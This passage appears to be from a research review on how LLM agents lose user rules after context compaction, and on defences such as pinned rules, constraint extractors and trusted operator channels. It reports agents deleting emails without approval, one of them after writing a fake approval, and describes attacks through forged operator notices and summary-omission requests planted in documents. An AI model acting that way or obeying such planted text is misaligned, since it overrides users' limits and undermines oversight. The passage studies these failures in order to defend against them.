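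A program must be able to check the rule using the proposed action and stored data. It can check "never change the number of passengers" this way, but not "don't bother the client unless it's important". Some rules also require the program to keep a record. One of the airline checks let the agent change a booking only if it had read that booking earlier in the session, so the program had to track what the agent had read.

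A list of permitted tools is easier to enforce. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports that models don't reliably obey a written list. Software that hid the forbidden tools and blocked calls to them cut unauthorised use to zero.

### Instructions pinned outside the summary

When a program can't check a rule, the model has to read it. The developer can pin the rule by having the program store its exact words and reinsert them after every compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this on seven models with nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The models never broke a rule while the full history was in their context. After compaction, they broke one in 30 per cent of runs, but never when the rule was pinned. Pinning took about 47 tokens.

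The 30 per cent figure depends on how short the summaries were. As Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. Pinning the rule didn't make the models overcautious. They completed 99 per cent of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90 per cent when it was in an ordinary, uncompacted history.

How much compaction increased violations depended heavily on where the rule first appeared. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the program preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the user had stated the rule in conversation, by 45 when it came from stored memory and by 33 when it came from a tool's output.

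Pinning fails if nobody recognises an instruction as a rule, or if the rule is only implied, so there is nothing to quote. A very long list of rules could also fill the available space. Adding 15 irrelevant rules did no harm in Chen's tests, but *Ghost in the Context* (2026) recommends that the program check in advance that all the rules fit, and block the action if they don't.

### Constraints extracted and stored separately

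Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to choose what to keep. It reads each user message as it arrives and adds standing instructions to a list, leaving out any that might not still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. After each compaction, the program appends the list to the summary. The table gives the results as percentages, averaged over the compaction methods.

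| Type of history | Constraints kept by compaction alone | Constraints kept by the extractor | Compliance after compaction alone | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 |
| Research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 |

A model that had never seen the constraint chose the compliant answer about half the time, so a model relying on compaction alone did little better than one given no instruction.

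Telling the summariser to preserve every standing instruction is simpler but helped much less. With that instruction, the better of two models kept 37.6 per cent of constraints on the chat histories. The extractor probably does better because it reads one message at a time instead of searching 100,000 tokens for a sentence.

The extractor most often missed instructions about actions, such as a ban on sending emails. It kept 88.2 per cent of these, compared with 97.1 per cent of preferences, such as using metric units. Forgetting a ban can do far more damage than forgetting a preference. The extractor also ignores rules in documents that the agent opens, because it looks for instructions only in the user's messages.

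The list can only grow, which causes trouble when a user withdraws an instruction. Suppose the user says "don't delete anything until I approve" and later approves. The first message goes on the list, but the second may not, because approving one clean-up isn't a standing instruction. After the next compaction, the agent may wait for permission it already has. If a user tells the agent never to ask for confirmation and later tells it always to ask, the list may hold both instructions, and only their order shows which is newer.

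### Reminders from the user

A user can also repeat the instruction. In the inbox experiment, when Wang and colleagues used the first message after compaction to restate the instruction to wait, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100. But the user has to realise that the agent needs a reminder, and the reminder is stored only in the conversation, so the next compaction may remove it too.

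In the remaining 13 cases, the model had the rule in its context but did not follow it, and no software check enforced it. In one session, the agent wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails.

The summaries may have contributed, because agents with and without a reminder worked from the same ones. If a summary describes the task as deleting promotional emails, the reminder contradicts it, and the model has to decide which to follow. The reminder also came only once. After that, the scripted user just told the agent to continue.

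Gamage (2026) found in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that models can stop obeying prohibitions as a conversation grows. Gamage gave models eight formatting rules during a simulated software failure. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 per cent of the time at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Two of the other three models with detailed data showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke a rule. Models may keep including the number because each reply that contains it gives them another example to copy, whereas a reply without bullet points doesn't mention the ban.

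Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance, though how early depended on the model. With 20 extra tool descriptions in the context, compliance with the bullet-point ban fell below half after about 11 turns for Mistral Large 3 and 7 for Qwen 3.5. A program could send such reminders automatically, but bans on deletion may lose their effect at a different rate from formatting rules.

### Notes the agent keeps itself

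Notes require the most from the agent, which chooses what to write, can change it later, and has to open the file at the right moment. Any of these steps can fail. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, even a complete copy of the history on disk brought no improvement.

Zahn and Chana make notes more exact by storing each fact as a separate record with its subject, property, value and source. Looking up records by subject and property gave the right answer every time, even with 10,000 facts. Searching by similarity of meaning found the right record only 20 per cent of the time when the facts were nearly identical. An exact lookup still works only if something prompts the agent to make it.

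### Outdated, conflicting and planted rules

An agent can also go wrong because it remembers a rule or fact that no longer applies. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 cases in which a later message makes an earlier memory outdated without saying so. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The tests check whether a model knows that the old memory no longer applies, whether it rejects a request that assumes it still does, and whether it gives suitable advice when the request mentions neither fact. The best model got 55.2 per cent right overall. Systems often found the newer message but still acted on the old one. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

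Searching by topic can still return an outdated memory, because an old message about cycling remains a close match for a question about commuting. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which, so that new evidence can invalidate a memory while the system keeps it as history. A stored permission could similarly include who gave it, when, and what would end it.

An agent shouldn't always follow the newest instruction, since it may come from somebody with no authority to change the rule. Chen found that agents violated pinned rules in only 2 per cent of runs when a tool's output contained a false notice that the rules had been withdrawn. A recent message impersonating the operator raised violations to 17 per cent. Stating that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rules reduced this only to 10 per cent. As long as real and forged orders both arrive as text,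 the model can't reliably tell them apart. Chen concludes that the operator needs a trusted channel outside the text. One example would be a settings page that the agent can't edit.

An outsider can also attack the summary by planting a request to omit certain rules in a document the agent reads. The summariser may then leave them out. With the most effective request, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke rules in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 40 per cent without a request. Pinning protects against this because the rule no longer depends on the summary. An extractor that takes instructions only from the user's messages is also harder to fool, unless the user pastes in the outsider's text.

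### When a conclusion or a fixed policy is enough

An agent can meet its commitments without the whole record if it keeps the right summary. The agent with a spending limit, for example, needs only the remaining balance, even though 100 purchases of 1 to 10 whole dollars each could produce 10¹⁰⁰ different records. The balance would no longer be enough if the user later asked how much each supplier had received.

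If the question is still open, the agent also needs to know how strong the evidence is. In the memory problem, one coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. After six more heads than tails, the odds favour the first coin by 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. Four further tails would reduce them to 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. The agent can work this out if it recorded "six more heads than tails". If it recorded only "it's the 60 per cent coin", it can't tell whether four tails should change its mind.

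*CompAct-Bench* (2026) describes this kind of error in a research task. The agent found a candidate, Emmanuel College, that matched two clues but contradicted two others, and it kept searching for 31 more actions. The researchers then had twelve models compact the agent's history at the point where it had found the college. Agents that continued from the summaries by ten of the models mostly failed early, after 2 to 22 actions. The quickest wrong answers followed summaries that called the question solved or explained away the contradictions.

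An agent can follow a fixed policy even after forgetting the reasons for it. This is safer than re-planning when forgetting leaves the agent unable to tell several decisions apart, so that it has to treat them all the same way, as in the absent-minded driver problem.

Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that runs on many phones and can't share information between them during the day. Suppose it has ten new articles to test. If every phone uses the same data and method to pick the article that looks best, they all show the same one, and the system learns almost nothing about the other nine. If the phones instead follow a policy of choosing at random, the system tests all ten.

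A fixed policy does badly when the facts behind it change, as in the broken-leg case. A developer can limit this risk by fixing only the decisions that are linked because the agent forgets, such as whether deletions need approval, and letting the agent re-plan the rest.

### Reasons to forget on purpose

Privacy rules may forbid an agent from remembering. Tewolde and colleagues describe a driving assistant that takes over when the driver makes a serious mistake. It needs to judge how good the driver is in general, but it isn't allowed to store information about them. If it also can't record that it has intervened before, it is absent-minded, and its designer has to choose one rule that works well for both first and later mistakes.

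*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making both storage and deletion auditable and, where possible, reversible, because an agent can keep sensitive data too long or delete something it still needs. Making deletion reversible conflicts with removing sensitive data, because the data must still exist to be restored. Sometimes the agent can delete the personal details and keep only the permission based on them.

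Forgetting can also make a deal possible. Suppose a report is equally likely to be genuine, and worth $100 to a buyer, or fake and worth nothing, and the seller won't take less than $60. The buyer will offer at most $50 before reading the report, and needn't pay after reading it because they already have the information. If the buyer's agent could read the report and be certain to forget it unless the buyer paid, the buyer and seller could agree on $80 if it was genuine. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses commitments of this kind. It also argues that negotiators who forget past offers can't hold out to build a reputation for toughness, which may help them reach agreement sooner.

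The other side has to be able to verify the forgetting, just as a memory cap supports cooperation only if the other player knows about it. Schlegel and Sun suggest running the agent in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that can prove which program it is running. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing timing and memory use.

Restarting an agent can free it from a corrupted record, such as the history of the drifting fund that several models inherited from GPT-4o mini. A developer could restart the agent with its original instructions and the fund's current holdings, but this would also erase any approvals and corrections that existed only in the old conversation.

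Game theorists also use imperfect recall to model agents that can't tell a test from real use. This kind of forgetting can benefit the people who have to decide whether to trust the agent.

Menon and colleagues argue that agents' inability to hold on to a goal over long tasks currently limits the risk of deception and manipulation, and that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. Their own results weaken both claims. The newer models barely drifted when they started from scratch, so the protection may already be disappearing. GPT-5.1 resisted even inherited drift but followed new instructions at once, so resisting drift doesn't have to mean resisting correction. A harmful goal could also fit in one line of a file, so keeping it needn't take much memory.

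Unreliable memory is also a poor safeguard because it might erase the user's restrictions while leaving a harmful tendency learned in training intact. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for safety norms that the models had probably learned in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Memory loss also makes agents less reliable as tasks get longer. In Chen's experiment, the violation rate rose from zero to 78 per cent after four compactions.
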